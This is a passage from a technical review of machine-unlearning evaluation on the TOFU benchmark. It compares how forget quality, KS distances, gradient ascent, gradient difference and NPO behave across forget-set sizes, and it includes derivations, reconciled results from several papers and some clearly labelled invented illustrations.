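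Scores for the untouched models agree well once they are converted to distances. For Llama-3.2-1B, Rezaei and colleagues' p-values correspond to distances of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.33 on the three splits, against 0.36, 0.39 and 0.35 in the OFMU comparison. On forget05, the two p-values differ by a factor of about 100. Two separately fine-tuned copies of the same model can easily differ by 0.03 in distance, so a hundredfold difference in forget quality on this split may mean very little.

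The two papers' results for unlearned models agree much less. NPO on forget05 scores 0.14 in both. But on forget10, gradient difference separates completely from the reference model in the OFMU tables, while its distance is about 0.25 in Rezaei and colleagues' results. RMU's distance is about 0.29 in the OFMU tables, a clear failure, and about 0.04 in theirs, a near-perfect score.

Dorna and colleagues' results also conflict with the OFMU tables. In their ranking, SimNPO came first on forget10 and had the best privacy score of the eight methods, 0.63 (the reference model scores 1). In the OFMU comparison, SimNPO with Llama-3.2-1B has a distance of about 0.96 on the same split, which is close to complete separation. The two scores measure different things, but both improve as a model becomes more like the reference model, so a method should not do well on one and almost as badly as possible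 on the other.

Tuning is the most likely reason for these gaps. For the small model, Rezaei and colleagues tried 60 combinations of learning rate, retain weight and stopping epoch for gradient difference, and 30 combinations for RMU. They chose the settings using a score that did not include forget quality. The OFMU results for individual methods therefore reflect particular settings, and a change between sizes could disappear with better settings.

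### Whether the score tracks forgetting

A distance that is comparable between forget-set sizes is useful only if it is related to forgetting. Two studies have examined whether it is, and they reach rather different conclusions because they judge the score by different criteria.

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve unlearning scores on forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts, in forms such as question-answer pairs, biographies and paraphrases, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. A faithful score should separate the two groups. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group is scored as having more knowledge than one from the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio got 0.95, the highest of the twelve, while wording overlap with the correct answer got 0.79.

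They then took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods and excluded those that had lost too much utility or had not forgotten according to the score being tested. They put the rest through two stress tests. In the first, they stored the weights at lower precision, which should not bring back knowledge that is gone. The truth ratio did well, at 0.92 out of 1. In the second, they trained the models on the forget set again and compared how quickly the score recovered in the unlearned and reference models. The truth ratio got only 0.43, because many models that had forgotten by this measure recovered much faster than a model learning the facts for the first time.

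Extraction strength ranked first on the three results combined, at 0.85, and the truth ratio ranked third, at 0.73. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest word for word.

This evidence supports the truth ratio more than it supports forget quality. Dorna and colleagues scored their own form of the ratio, not the p-value computed from it, and they used only one forget-set size. Even if the ratio is a good measure, the p-value can still change with *n*.

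Cho and colleagues tested forget quality itself and were much more critical. They compared it with FADE, a score they designed to measure whether two models give the same answers with the same probabilities. For each forget-set question, they sample 100 answers from the reference model and 100 from the unlearned model, and compute

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ref}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{unl}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

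The first term is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the reference model's answers, and the second is large when the reference model assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. Identical models score 0. Unlike a p-value, FADE is an average, so using more questions makes it less noisy but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

They unlearned each of the three TOFU splits from Llama-3.1-8B with five methods, using three random seeds. They also calculated FADE between reference models trained with different seeds, to measure how close two models are when neither has seen the forget set. No method got near that baseline on any split, although several improved forget quality substantially. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE got worse as unlearning went on.

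The clearest conflict was on forget10, where inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality and good model utility. One question in that set asks for the profession of an invented author's father. Reference models guess, with answers such as "a dermatologist" or "a professional photographer". Across ten such guesses, three reference models gave negative log-probabilities between 0.9 and 10.6 (lower means more likely). The model unlearned with inverted hinge loss gave the same guesses values between 156 and 209, and it typically answered by repeating the word "the". Like the broken model in the Brenning example, it still had truth ratios close to the reference model's.

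Forget quality also depends on which prepared answers the test uses. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones for a model unlearned on forget01, the log of forget quality dropped from −5.03 to −31.05. A drop makes sense, since the model could still recite the original answers.

The numbers are harder to interpret. With 40 questions the logarithm cannot go below −22.7, so the score of −31.05 must come from a larger test. The reported starting value for the untouched model, −20.73, would mean a distance of about 0.98 on 40 questions, while other untouched models have distances of 0.36 to 0.43. On 400 questions it would mean a distance of 0.35, which is close to that range. Until the number of questions is clear, these scores should not go in the same table as other forget01 results.

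Both studies support only limited use of the KS distance. It can show that an unlearned model still favours the right answers in a way the reference model does not. A small distance is much weaker evidence that the model behaves like one that never saw the data, so a sweep over forget-set sizes also needs to report model utility and some of the model's answers.

### Making the scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to report, with every forget quality score, *D*, the number of questions *n*, and which model has the higher truth ratios at the widest gap. The test already computes *D*, so this takes no extra work. For older papers, the conversion formula usually recovers *D* well enough if *n* is known and the score is well above the minimum.

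The distance is still not perfectly comparable between sizes, because chance makes it larger in small samples. For two independent samples from the same distribution, the average distance is about 0.19 with 40 questions and 0.06 with 400. A perfect method could therefore seem to improve as the forget set grows.

Using samples of equal size removes this difference. The experimenter can draw 40 questions from each larger forget set, calculate the distance, repeat this a few hundred times and report the average and range. Drawing all the questions about two authors each time is better than drawing 40 scattered questions, because questions about the same author are related and forget01 contains exactly two authors. The averages are comparable only with other results on 40 questions, and they will be higher than the distance on the full set. If the forget sets turn out to be nested, scoring the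 forget01 questions at every size is even better.

The target distance for an unlearning method is the distance between two reference models trained on the same retain set with different seeds. Neither model has seen the forget set, so this is roughly the closest an unlearning method can get to a reference model.

Maini and colleagues' comparisons between reference models for different splits give a rough idea of this distance. Their p-values of 0.77 and 0.99 on the 40 questions common to all three forget sets correspond to distances of 0.15 and 0.10, and a value of 0.87 on 200 questions corresponds to 0.06. All three distances are below the averages expected from chance alone. This is probably because the KS test assumes independent samples, but both models are tested on the same questions, and a wrong answer that is likely under one model tends to be likely under the other. If so, the usual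 p-values are somewhat too high for unlearned models, and comparison with a second reference model is a fairer standard than the 0.05 threshold.

The choice of standard can change the conclusion of a sweep, as in this invented example.

| | forget01 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.40 | 0.0008 |
| Distance, unlearned model to reference | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Distance, second reference to reference | 0.12 | 0.05 |
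| Difference between the two distances | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The method fails on the larger set by forget quality but does better there by distance alone. Comparison with the second reference model shows that the method misses the achievable distance by about the same amount at both sizes, so this sweep gives no good reason to think that size matters. With one model of each kind, a gap of 0.01 is well within the noise. Repeating the comparison with the training seeds and author draws already in the sweep would show how large a difference must be to exceed that noise. This requires one more fine-tuning run for each forget set.

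## Gradient ascent and unbounded losses

Gradient ascent is the simplest method in these sweeps, and its results change sharply with the size of the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each answer, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Gradient ascent raises that loss. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

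over the *n* question-answer pairs in the forget set. A probability can come arbitrarily close to zero, and its logarithm then falls without limit, so this is an unbounded loss. Cutting an answer's probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰ lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in ten billion, although the first change makes no practical difference to what the model writes.

### A push that does not fade

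Zhang and colleagues explain the consequences with a small classifier. It has one weight vector *θ* per class, computes a score for each class by multiplying that vector with the input *x*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For the correct class *l*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l} \log p_l = (1 - p_l)\,x$$

At a given probability *p*, ordinary training adds a multiple of this vector to the weights, and gradient ascent subtracts the same multiple. As ordinary training raises *p* towards 1, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks to 0 and learning stops by itself. Gradient ascent instead lowers *p*, which makes the factor grow. If the model initially gives the right class a probability of 98%, the factor starts at 0.02. It reaches 0.50 when the probability has fallen to 50% and 0.99 when it has fallen to 1%, then stays near 1. An example that the model has already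 forgotten therefore changes the weights about fifty times as much at each step as it did at the start, for as long as training lasts.

The same calculation for a wrong class *k* gives a gradient of −*p*ₖ*x*, so ascent raises each wrong class's score in proportion to its current probability. If one wrong word has a probability of 0.7 and another has 0.1, the next step raises the first word's score seven times as much. This may partly explain why collapsed models so often repeat a single word.

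Language models show the same runaway behaviour. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, track the gap in log-probability between the right token and its strongest competitor. Under gradient ascent this gap falls towards minus infinity, and utility collapses within tens of steps. A five-epoch run on forget01 takes only about six steps, so it may end before the collapse.

### Adding a retain term

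Maini and colleagues tested two variants that try to hold the rest of the model in place. With *L* for the average training loss on a set of examples, gradient difference minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set})$$

The KL variant keeps the first term and replaces the second with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the next-token predictions of the untouched model and the current model differ on retained text.

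Neither variant removes the underlying problem. The retain term cannot fall below zero, but the ascent term can fall without limit, so their sum can too. If the loss on the forget set rises from 1 to 100 while the loss on the retain set rises from 0.1 to 5, the total improves by about 94. The retain term does counteract changes that start to hurt retained answers, but the model can still drift without limit in directions that the sampled retained pairs do not constrain.

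*Stable Forgetting* (2025) supports this reading. It proves that weights and gradients in a simple feed-forward network can diverge under gradient ascent on cross-entropy loss. In its experiments, weights also grow excessively under gradient difference, which suggests that the ascent term is the main source of the instability. The proof covers only pure ascent, so the evidence for instability under gradient difference is experimental.

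### The first TOFU trajectories

In 2024 Maini and colleagues plotted each run as a path, with model utility on the horizontal axis and forget quality on the vertical axis. A good method would move straight up. On forget01 the paths were nearly vertical but stopped at too low a forget quality, 0.01 or less for Llama-2-7B and below 0.001 for Phi-1.5. On forget05 and forget10 the paths bent sharply left as utility fell.

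Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish on all four sets of questions after only two epochs, or about 12 steps on forget05 and 25 on forget10, even with methods that used retained data. After two epochs of the KL variant, the Llama-2-7B model was asked what was next in the career of Raven Marais, an invented author. It began a sentence about a successful series and ended it with "running running running".

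Several of the final forget05 models nevertheless had high forget quality, and some points on the gradient ascent path came very close to the reference model's score. Gibberish can also score highly, so these points are poor evidence of forgetting.

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) repeats the forget05 test with Llama-2-7B and reports the order in which the metrics change. With gradient ascent, gradient difference and the KL variant, forget quality first rises, then utility drops suddenly, and then forget quality collapses too. A task-vector method that avoids ascent shows no such collapse, although its forget quality stays far from the reference model's. The sudden drop therefore doesn't occur in every unlearning run on ten authors.

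### Whether ascent passes on two authors

Zhang and colleagues found that forget quality on forget01 peaked at the sixth step of gradient ascent, with or without a retain term. On the larger splits, forget quality also rose and then fell, but it never reached 0.05.

On forget01, some simple methods passed the 0.05 threshold in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but none did in the tests by Maini and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' wording implies that gradient ascent was among those that passed, though they also tested preference methods that Maini and colleagues did not.

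Several differences in procedure could produce this result:

- **Length of the run.** Maini and colleagues stopped their Llama-2-7B runs after five epochs, and Zhang and colleagues after ten.
- **Learning rate.** The original Llama run ended at about the step where Zhang and colleagues found the peak, but the two models may not have moved equally far by then. Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate to zero over the whole run. If Maini and colleagues did the same over their shorter run, the longer run had accumulated about 40% more learning rate by step six.
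- **Choice of checkpoint.** Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at its best point, which favours any method that passes briefly through a good state.
- **Averaging.** They also averaged forget quality over five seeds, so one seed with a high p-value could lift the mean above the threshold.
- **Software.** locuslab, which hosts TOFU's code on GitHub, has since replaced the evaluation pipeline. It warns that Llama-2 results are hard to reproduce because of randomness in the attention code, and that the paper's numbers may change.

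The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because only three questions separate "never above 0.01" from "meaningful forgetting". With 40 questions, a model scores above 0.05 if the two cumulative curves differ by at most 12 questions at their widest gap, and below 0.01 if they differ by at least 15. In the earlier test with five training seeds, gradient ascent's forget01 scores covered almost the whole possible range, which suggests that chance alone could easily move a model by three questions.

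Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also report mixed results for gradient ascent on forget01. It clearly passes with Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 0.28, and clearly fails with Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.0002. The Llama-2-7B score corresponds to a KS distance of 0.48, slightly worse than the untouched model's 0.43. That run may have passed its peak, since these models trained for up to ten epochs. Overall, the evidence suggests that ascent on two authors can pass the test for a few steps, depending on the model, the seed and the learning rate.

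### Utility and forgetting come apart

The same tables show the clearest contrast between ascent with and without a retain term. All runs used a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and at most ten epochs, or about 12, 62 and 125 steps on the three splits.

| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| Gradient ascent, utility | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, KS distance | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
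| Gradient difference, utility | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference, KS distance | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Gradient ascent, utility | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, KS distance | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference, utility | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference, KS distance | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before unlearning, the larger model had a utility of about 0.64 and the smaller one 0.60. Gradient ascent alone destroys the utility of both models on forget05 and forget10. Gradient difference has the same ascent term and takes the same number of steps, but it preserves most of the utility. For both models, utility after gradient difference is lowest on the smallest split. This suggests that an unbounded loss does not necessarily do more harm to the rest of the model as the forget set grows.

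A likely explanation is the extra retain data. With one retained pair for every forget-set pair, ten epochs of forget10 include 4,000 retained examples, against 400 for forget01, so the longer run includes more training that can restore utility as well as more ascent. If utility dips and then recovers, as in Maini and colleagues' gradient difference runs, a table with one value per run shows only the recovered utility. Recovery is not guaranteed, however. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* shows serious utility loss for gradient difference on forget05.

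On forget05 and forget10, the truth ratios of the gradient difference models had almost no overlap with the reference model's, and forget quality was at or near the lowest value the test can produce. These models answer retained questions fairly well, but they do not treat the forgotten authors as a model that had never learned about them would. In the forget10 rankings by Dorna and colleagues, gradient difference likewise did badly only when privacy scores counted. Judged by utility alone, gradient difference would seem insensitive to forget-set size.

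The distance of 1.00 depends on the training settings as well as the loss. In Rezaei and colleagues' forget10 runs, different settings brought it down to about 0.25, presumably by stopping the ascent earlier or giving the retain term more weight.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's paper is inconsistent about these runs. Its text describes gradient difference as sacrificing utility entirely, but its tables contradict this. A separate test with five random forget sets of the forget05 size gives gradient ascent a forget quality of 0.26 and a utility of 0.18 on Llama-2-7B, while the main table gives about 10⁻¹¹⁹ and 0.00. An appendix defines forget quality as the drop in accuracy or likelihood on the forget set rather than as a p-value, which may explain part of the gap in forget quality but would not explain the gap in utility. Other sources also report that ascent alone ruins the model on larger splits,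 so the broad pattern is reliable, but differences of about 0.05 between cells of the table are not.

### How fast the two losses diverge

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem, numbered 2 in their paper, that compares gradient ascent with NPO, whose loss weakens the push on answers the model has already suppressed. The theorem concerns logistic regression with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent with step size *η* for *t* steps on *n* forget-set examples. If *X* is the matrix whose rows are the examples, the distance between the current weights and the starting weights is

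$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|_{X^\top X} = \|X(\theta_t - \theta_0)\|_2$$

This is the square root of the summed squared changes in the model's scores on the forget set. For gradient ascent the theorem puts it between two constant multiples of

$$\frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For NPO, with a step size of at most 1, it lies between two expressions of the form

$$C\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(C'\,\frac{\eta\,t}{n} + 1\right)$$

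which share *C* and differ in *C′*. The constants depend on the lengths of the inputs, the starting weights and, for NPO, the setting *β* that controls how soon the push weakens. They do not depend on *n* or *t*. Gradient ascent therefore diverges linearly in the number of steps and NPO only logarithmically. NPO's loss has a floor, but its weights never quite stop moving.

If all *n* scores change by the same amount, the distance is √*n* times that amount. Dividing by √*n* therefore gives the typical movement per example, which the proof also bounds directly. This movement is proportional to *s* = *ηt*/*n* for gradient ascent and to log(1 + *C′s*) for NPO. With the remaining constants set to 1, the proof's formula for NPO becomes (1/*β*) log(1 + *βs*), and the movement in log-odds is as follows.

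| *s* | Gradient ascent | NPO, *β* = 1 | NPO, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 24 |

At *β* = 0.1, a common choice, the two losses are almost the same early in training but differ widely later, so a short run may not show that one of them is unbounded below.

The movement per example depends on forget-set size only through *t*/*n*. In the theorem every step uses the whole forget set, while TOFU uses batches of 32. An example's average share of a step is 1/*n* in both cases, because in TOFU it makes up 1/32 of its batch and appears in about 32 of every *n* steps. At five epochs, *t*/*n* is 0.156 on forget01 (6.25/40), forget05 (31.25/200) and forget10 (62.5/400). At a fixed number of epochs, then, the theorem alone predicts that forget-set size has no effect on how far each answer moves, for either loss.

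The results contradict that prediction. Gradient difference leaves Llama-2-7B at a distance of 0.40 on forget01 and 1.00 on forget05, after the same number of passes over each answer. The examples must therefore be linked by something the theorem does not cover.

One candidate is the optimizer. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, and its exact rates do not carry over to AdamW, which rescales every update. The more important omission is overlap between examples. The theorem requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, and it requires the examples to be nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one hardly changes the model's score on another. It limits the overlap between any two examples, measured as the absolute value of their dot product, to a constant divided by *n*, so the limit is ten times smaller with 400 examples than with 40.

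TOFU's fictitious author biographies fit this assumption poorly, since they all came from one prompt template and many of the questions share a form. Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the word pairs in the forget10 forget set also occur in its retain set. Shared word pairs are only a rough proxy for shared gradients, but near-orthogonal gradients seem unlikely.

### Interference

Interference is the change that a step on one example causes in the model's output on another. It is easy to write down in the theorem's setting, where the total weight change is a weighted sum of the forget-set inputs, with weights *αᵢ*. The score of a retained example *x*ᵣ then changes by

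$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(x_i \cdot x_r)$$

If the retained example is orthogonal to the whole forget set, every term is zero, and gradient ascent could run forever without affecting it, even though the loss is unbounded. If they overlap, each forgotten example adds a little, and the total depends on whether the additions point the same way.

In a hypothetical example, each of *n* forgotten examples shifts the log-odds of one retained answer by 0.05 over five epochs. The model starts with log-odds of 2 for that answer, a probability of 0.88. The total shift is 0.05 × *n* if every example lowers the log-odds, but typically about 0.05 × √*n* if the signs are random, because the shifts mostly cancel.

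| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten examples | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Total shift, all aligned | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Probability left after that shift | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 |
| Typical total shift, random signs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Probability left if that shift is harmful | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

No single example does more harm on forget10 than on forget01. If the shifts are aligned, the retained answer still has a probability of about one half after the model forgets two authors, but almost zero after it forgets ten. If the signs are random, the model keeps the answer at every forget-set size. Real data probably fall between these cases. Steps that teach a model to avoid fluent biographical sentences would push in the same direction for every author, whereas steps against a particular birthplace might raise the probability of the correct answer for one retained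 author and lower it for another.

Forget-set examples interfere with each other in the same way. Gradient ascent raises the loss on each forget10 answer directly, and the updates for the other 399 examples also raise it somewhat. This could explain why forgetting goes too far on large splits after the same number of epochs.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that this dependence between the two sets is why ascent often fails. When the forget set is a random sample of the data, a reference model should perform about as well on it as on new test data, so lowering performance on the forget set also lowers test performance. They also analyse logistic regression with ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set, as in gradient difference. When the sets are correlated, this procedure can move steadily away from the reference model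 and settle further from it than the original model was. The gradient difference models on forget05 fit that description, since their distance rose from 0.39 before unlearning to 1.00 after it. However, TOFU removes whole authors, so its forget sets are not random samples of questions, and the match is only suggestive.

A direct measurement of interference on TOFU would be more convincing. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri come close with a difficulty index for forget-set examples, which correlates with the resulting loss of utility at 0.71 for gradient ascent and 0.58 for gradient difference. But the index sums an example's gradient size, its distance from a target loss, and a term that *rises* as the forget and retain gradients become less alike. Interference should be worst when those gradients are most alike, because ascent then directly undoes what the model learned from the retained data. The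 correlation does show that some examples reduce utility much more than others, which is another reason to draw several forget sets at each size.

### Dividing the damage

Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of an unbounded loss, because it holds the size of the forget set fixed. They trained a small classifier with 128 adjustable weights to forget 200 examples while keeping 1,000 others. Both gradient ascent and NPO with a retain term came close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. With further training, gradient ascent's predictions on the retained examples diverged, with or without a retain term. NPO with a retain term drifted slowly and then levelled off, even though it used ten times the learning rate in one version of the test. With 128 weights, the 200 examples cannot all be orthogonal, so the advantage of a loss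 whose gradient fades extends beyond the theorem's conditions.

On this account, the unbounded loss causes what happens *after* the model has forgotten, including the peak followed by a decline and the overshoot that leaves truth ratios completely separated. It doesn't explain why forget sets of two and twenty authors give different results after the same number of epochs. Explaining that requires considering run length and interference together, because they multiply in the linear model. Under gradient ascent, each example's contribution grows in proportion to *t*/*n*, so the sum over *n* aligned examples grows in proportion to *t*, regardless of the size of the forget set. Extending the invented illustration to runs of equal length shows this.

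| Total shift on the retained answer | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five epochs, aligned | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Five epochs, random signs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 62 steps, aligned | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 steps, random signs | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

For the same number of steps, a small forget set does as much harm as a large one when the shifts are aligned. When the signs of the shifts are random, the small set does more harm because gradient ascent is applied repeatedly to the same few examples. The extra damage on forget10 in a standard sweep would then come entirely from the longer run, and interference would determine how much harm each step does.

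Published results also suggest that the number of steps, more than the size of the forget set, determines when gradient ascent without a retain term collapses. On forget01, which contains only two authors, its forget quality falls after the sixth step, and its utility on the smaller Llama model is down to 0.35 by the end of a ten-epoch run. If collapse happens within tens of steps, it would ruin a run of 62 or 125 steps but not one of 12. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) repeats the usual advice that gradient ascent often works on smaller datasets and should last only a few epochs. In a fixed-epoch sweep, using a smaller dataset and training for fewer epochs are largely the same precaution, since both keep the number of steps low.

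Most of the fall in gradient ascent's utility between forget01 and forget10 is therefore probably due to the extra steps, which keep interfering with retained knowledge because the loss has no minimum. The linear model could be wrong about this because it assumes that the overlap between examples stays constant during training and is the same for every author. Forgetting twenty authors may affect many more kinds of retained knowledge than forgetting two. Running gradient ascent on forget01 for 62 steps, with the learning-rate schedule of a forget10 run and several draws of authors, would settle much of the question. If utility still collapses, the number of authors matters little; otherwise, the larger set does harm that the step count cannot explain.

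## Negative preference optimization from 1% to 90%

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) from a method for training chat models on human preferences. NPO weakens its updates against an answer as the answer's probability falls, whereas gradient ascent keeps them at full strength.

### From preferences to a forgetting loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. With *P* for the current model and *P*₀ for the untouched model, the loss for one pair is

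$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y_{\text{pref}}\mid x)}{P_0(y_{\text{pref}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y_{\text{rej}}\mid x)}{P_0(y_{\text{rej}}\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability and the rejected answer loses it, both measured against the untouched model. (Papers on NPO call the untouched model the "reference model", a term that here means the model trained without the forget set.)

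A deletion request supplies answers to reject but none to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred term, which amounts to assuming a preferred answer whose probability never changes. After doubling the result and averaging over the forget set, they get

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

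Before unlearning, every ratio is 1 and the loss is (2/*β*) log 2, or 13.9 at *β* = 0.1. As the answers' probabilities approach zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. This bound comes from the 1 inside the logarithm. Without it, the loss would be gradient ascent up to a constant factor. NPO also becomes gradient ascent as *β* approaches zero.

The gradient is the gradient ascent gradient with a weight on each answer:

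$$W_i = \frac{2P(y_i\mid x_i)^\beta}{P(y_i\mid x_i)^\beta+P_0(y_i\mid x_i)^\beta} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta d_i}}$$

Here *dᵢ* is how far the answer's log-probability has fallen, in nats. A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, *β* = 0.1 | NPO, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 50 nats | 1 | 0.013 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
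| 100 nats | 1 | 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

The fall in log-probability is summed over the whole answer, so the same fall lowers the probability per token less in a longer answer. If two answers of eight and 40 tokens both start at a typical probability of 0.60 per token, a fall of 10 nats takes the shorter one to 0.17 and the longer one only to 0.47. NPO still reduces its weight on both answers equally.

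### What AdamW does to the weighting

AdamW might undo this slowdown. It divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, so if every weight fell to 0.013, it could scale the small gradient back up and NPO would move as fast as gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is scale-invariant, so changing the weights on the loss terms leaves the effective learning rate the same.

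The objection holds for a constant factor. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.013 throughout the run changes almost nothing. A weight that shrinks during the run does reduce the updates, because AdamW's measure of gradient size adjusts slowly. With the usual default settings, it averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than any run on TOFU's standard splits. Suppose the gradient has size 1 for 20 steps and size 0.01 for the next 80. At step 100 the running measure is still about 0.44, so the update is only about 2% of its full size. Over several thousand steps, the early gradients would drop out of the average and the updates would grow again.

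The weighting also changes the direction of each update, which rescaling the update cannot undo. In a batch where half the answers keep their original log-probability and half have fallen by 50 nats, NPO at *β* = 0.1 weights the unchanged answers about 75 times as heavily as the others, while gradient ascent gives both halves similar weight. With a retain term, the retained data make up more of each step as the forget-set weights shrink, so the run gradually becomes ordinary training on retained data, which does not happen with gradient ascent.

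None of this protects the model at the start of training, when every weight is 1. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the weights on forget05 and found most still close to 1 in the first epoch. NPO therefore began much like gradient ascent and lost more utility in the early epochs than SimNPO, the variant they propose.

### Results at 1%, 5% and 10%

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO alone, with a retain term, and with a penalty for drifting from the untouched model's predictions on retained data. On forget01, all three versions had nearly perfect forget quality. On forget05, only NPO methods passed the 0.05 threshold. On forget10, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

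Plotting each method at its best epoch probably overstates NPO's performance less than gradient ascent's, because NPO's forget quality leveled off after several epochs and stayed there. NPO's answers were also readable. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave a fluent sentence in the usual form but with the wrong facts.

The retain term mattered more on larger forget sets. When Zhang and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 5 on forget10, utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then declined. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. A reference model also answers fluently but wrongly, so this combination should bring the unlearned model's truth ratios closer to the reference model's.

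*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports less favourable results for NPO on forget10. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, NPO methods had higher forget quality than gradient ascent methods, which scored near zero, but NPO scores were still noticeably lower than on the smaller splits. Part of this drop could come from the larger number of questions in the test.

### Forgetting 20% to 90%

TOFU reserves 10% of its data for evaluation, so a forget set can contain at most 90%. Zhang and colleagues built larger forget sets, up to that limit. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term and the amount of training used.

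| | forget10 | forget20 | forget30 | forget50 | forget90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors to forget | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| Forget quality, retain weight 1 | above 0.05 | above 0.05 | above 0.05 | about 0.001 | – |
| Forget quality, higher retain weight | – | – | – | above 0.05 (weight 5) | above 0.05 (weight 12) |
| Unlearning steps, ten epochs | 125 | 250 | 375 | 625 | 1,125 |
| Steps to retrain on the rest, five epochs | 562 | 500 | 438 | 312 | 62 |
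| Largest share of the forget set scored | 75% | 38% | 25% | 15% | 8% |

No other method passed on forget20 or forget30. With the higher retain weights, utility stayed above 0.55 on forget50 and forget90.

The last row reflects the scoring, which used at most 300 of the forget10 questions at each of these sizes. With 300 questions, a forget quality of 0.001 corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.16, and a pass requires a distance of at most 0.11. Raising the retain weight on forget50 therefore reduced the distance by the equivalent of at least 15 questions. However, the scores cover only twenty of the 180 authors in forget90. If the model forgot those twenty well and some of the other 160 badly, forget quality would not show it.

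The rows on training steps raise a different doubt, which is whether unlearning at this scale differs much from retraining. Each unlearning step uses 32 retained pairs as well as 32 forget-set pairs, if the sampling is one to one. On forget20, unlearning and retraining then both process 16,000 pairs. On forget90, unlearning processes 72,000 pairs and retraining only 2,000, so retraining is 36 times cheaper and gives an exact result. (This comparison applies to facts learned in fine-tuning. If the facts came from pretraining, retraining would mean repeating the pretraining.)

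The two procedures also come to train the model in similar ways. A retain weight of 12 gives the retain term 12 times the weight of the forgetting term at the start, and about 900 times at *β* = 0.1 once the log-probability of the forget-set answers has fallen by 50 nats. From then on, the run trains almost entirely on the 400 retained pairs, the only pairs the reference model was trained on, so it would not be surprising if the two models ended up with similar truth ratios. Training with the retain term alone for the same 1,125 steps would show how much of the forgetting comes from NPO and how much comes from overwriting old facts through long training on a small dataset.

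### The apparent dip at 5%

In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's comparison, NPO on Llama-2-7B does well at forgetting two authors, poorly at ten and well again at twenty. The table shows the scores Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report, and adds approximate KS distances.

| NPO | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| Forget quality | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| KS distance | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
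| Model utility | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Forget quality | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| KS distance | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Model utility | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
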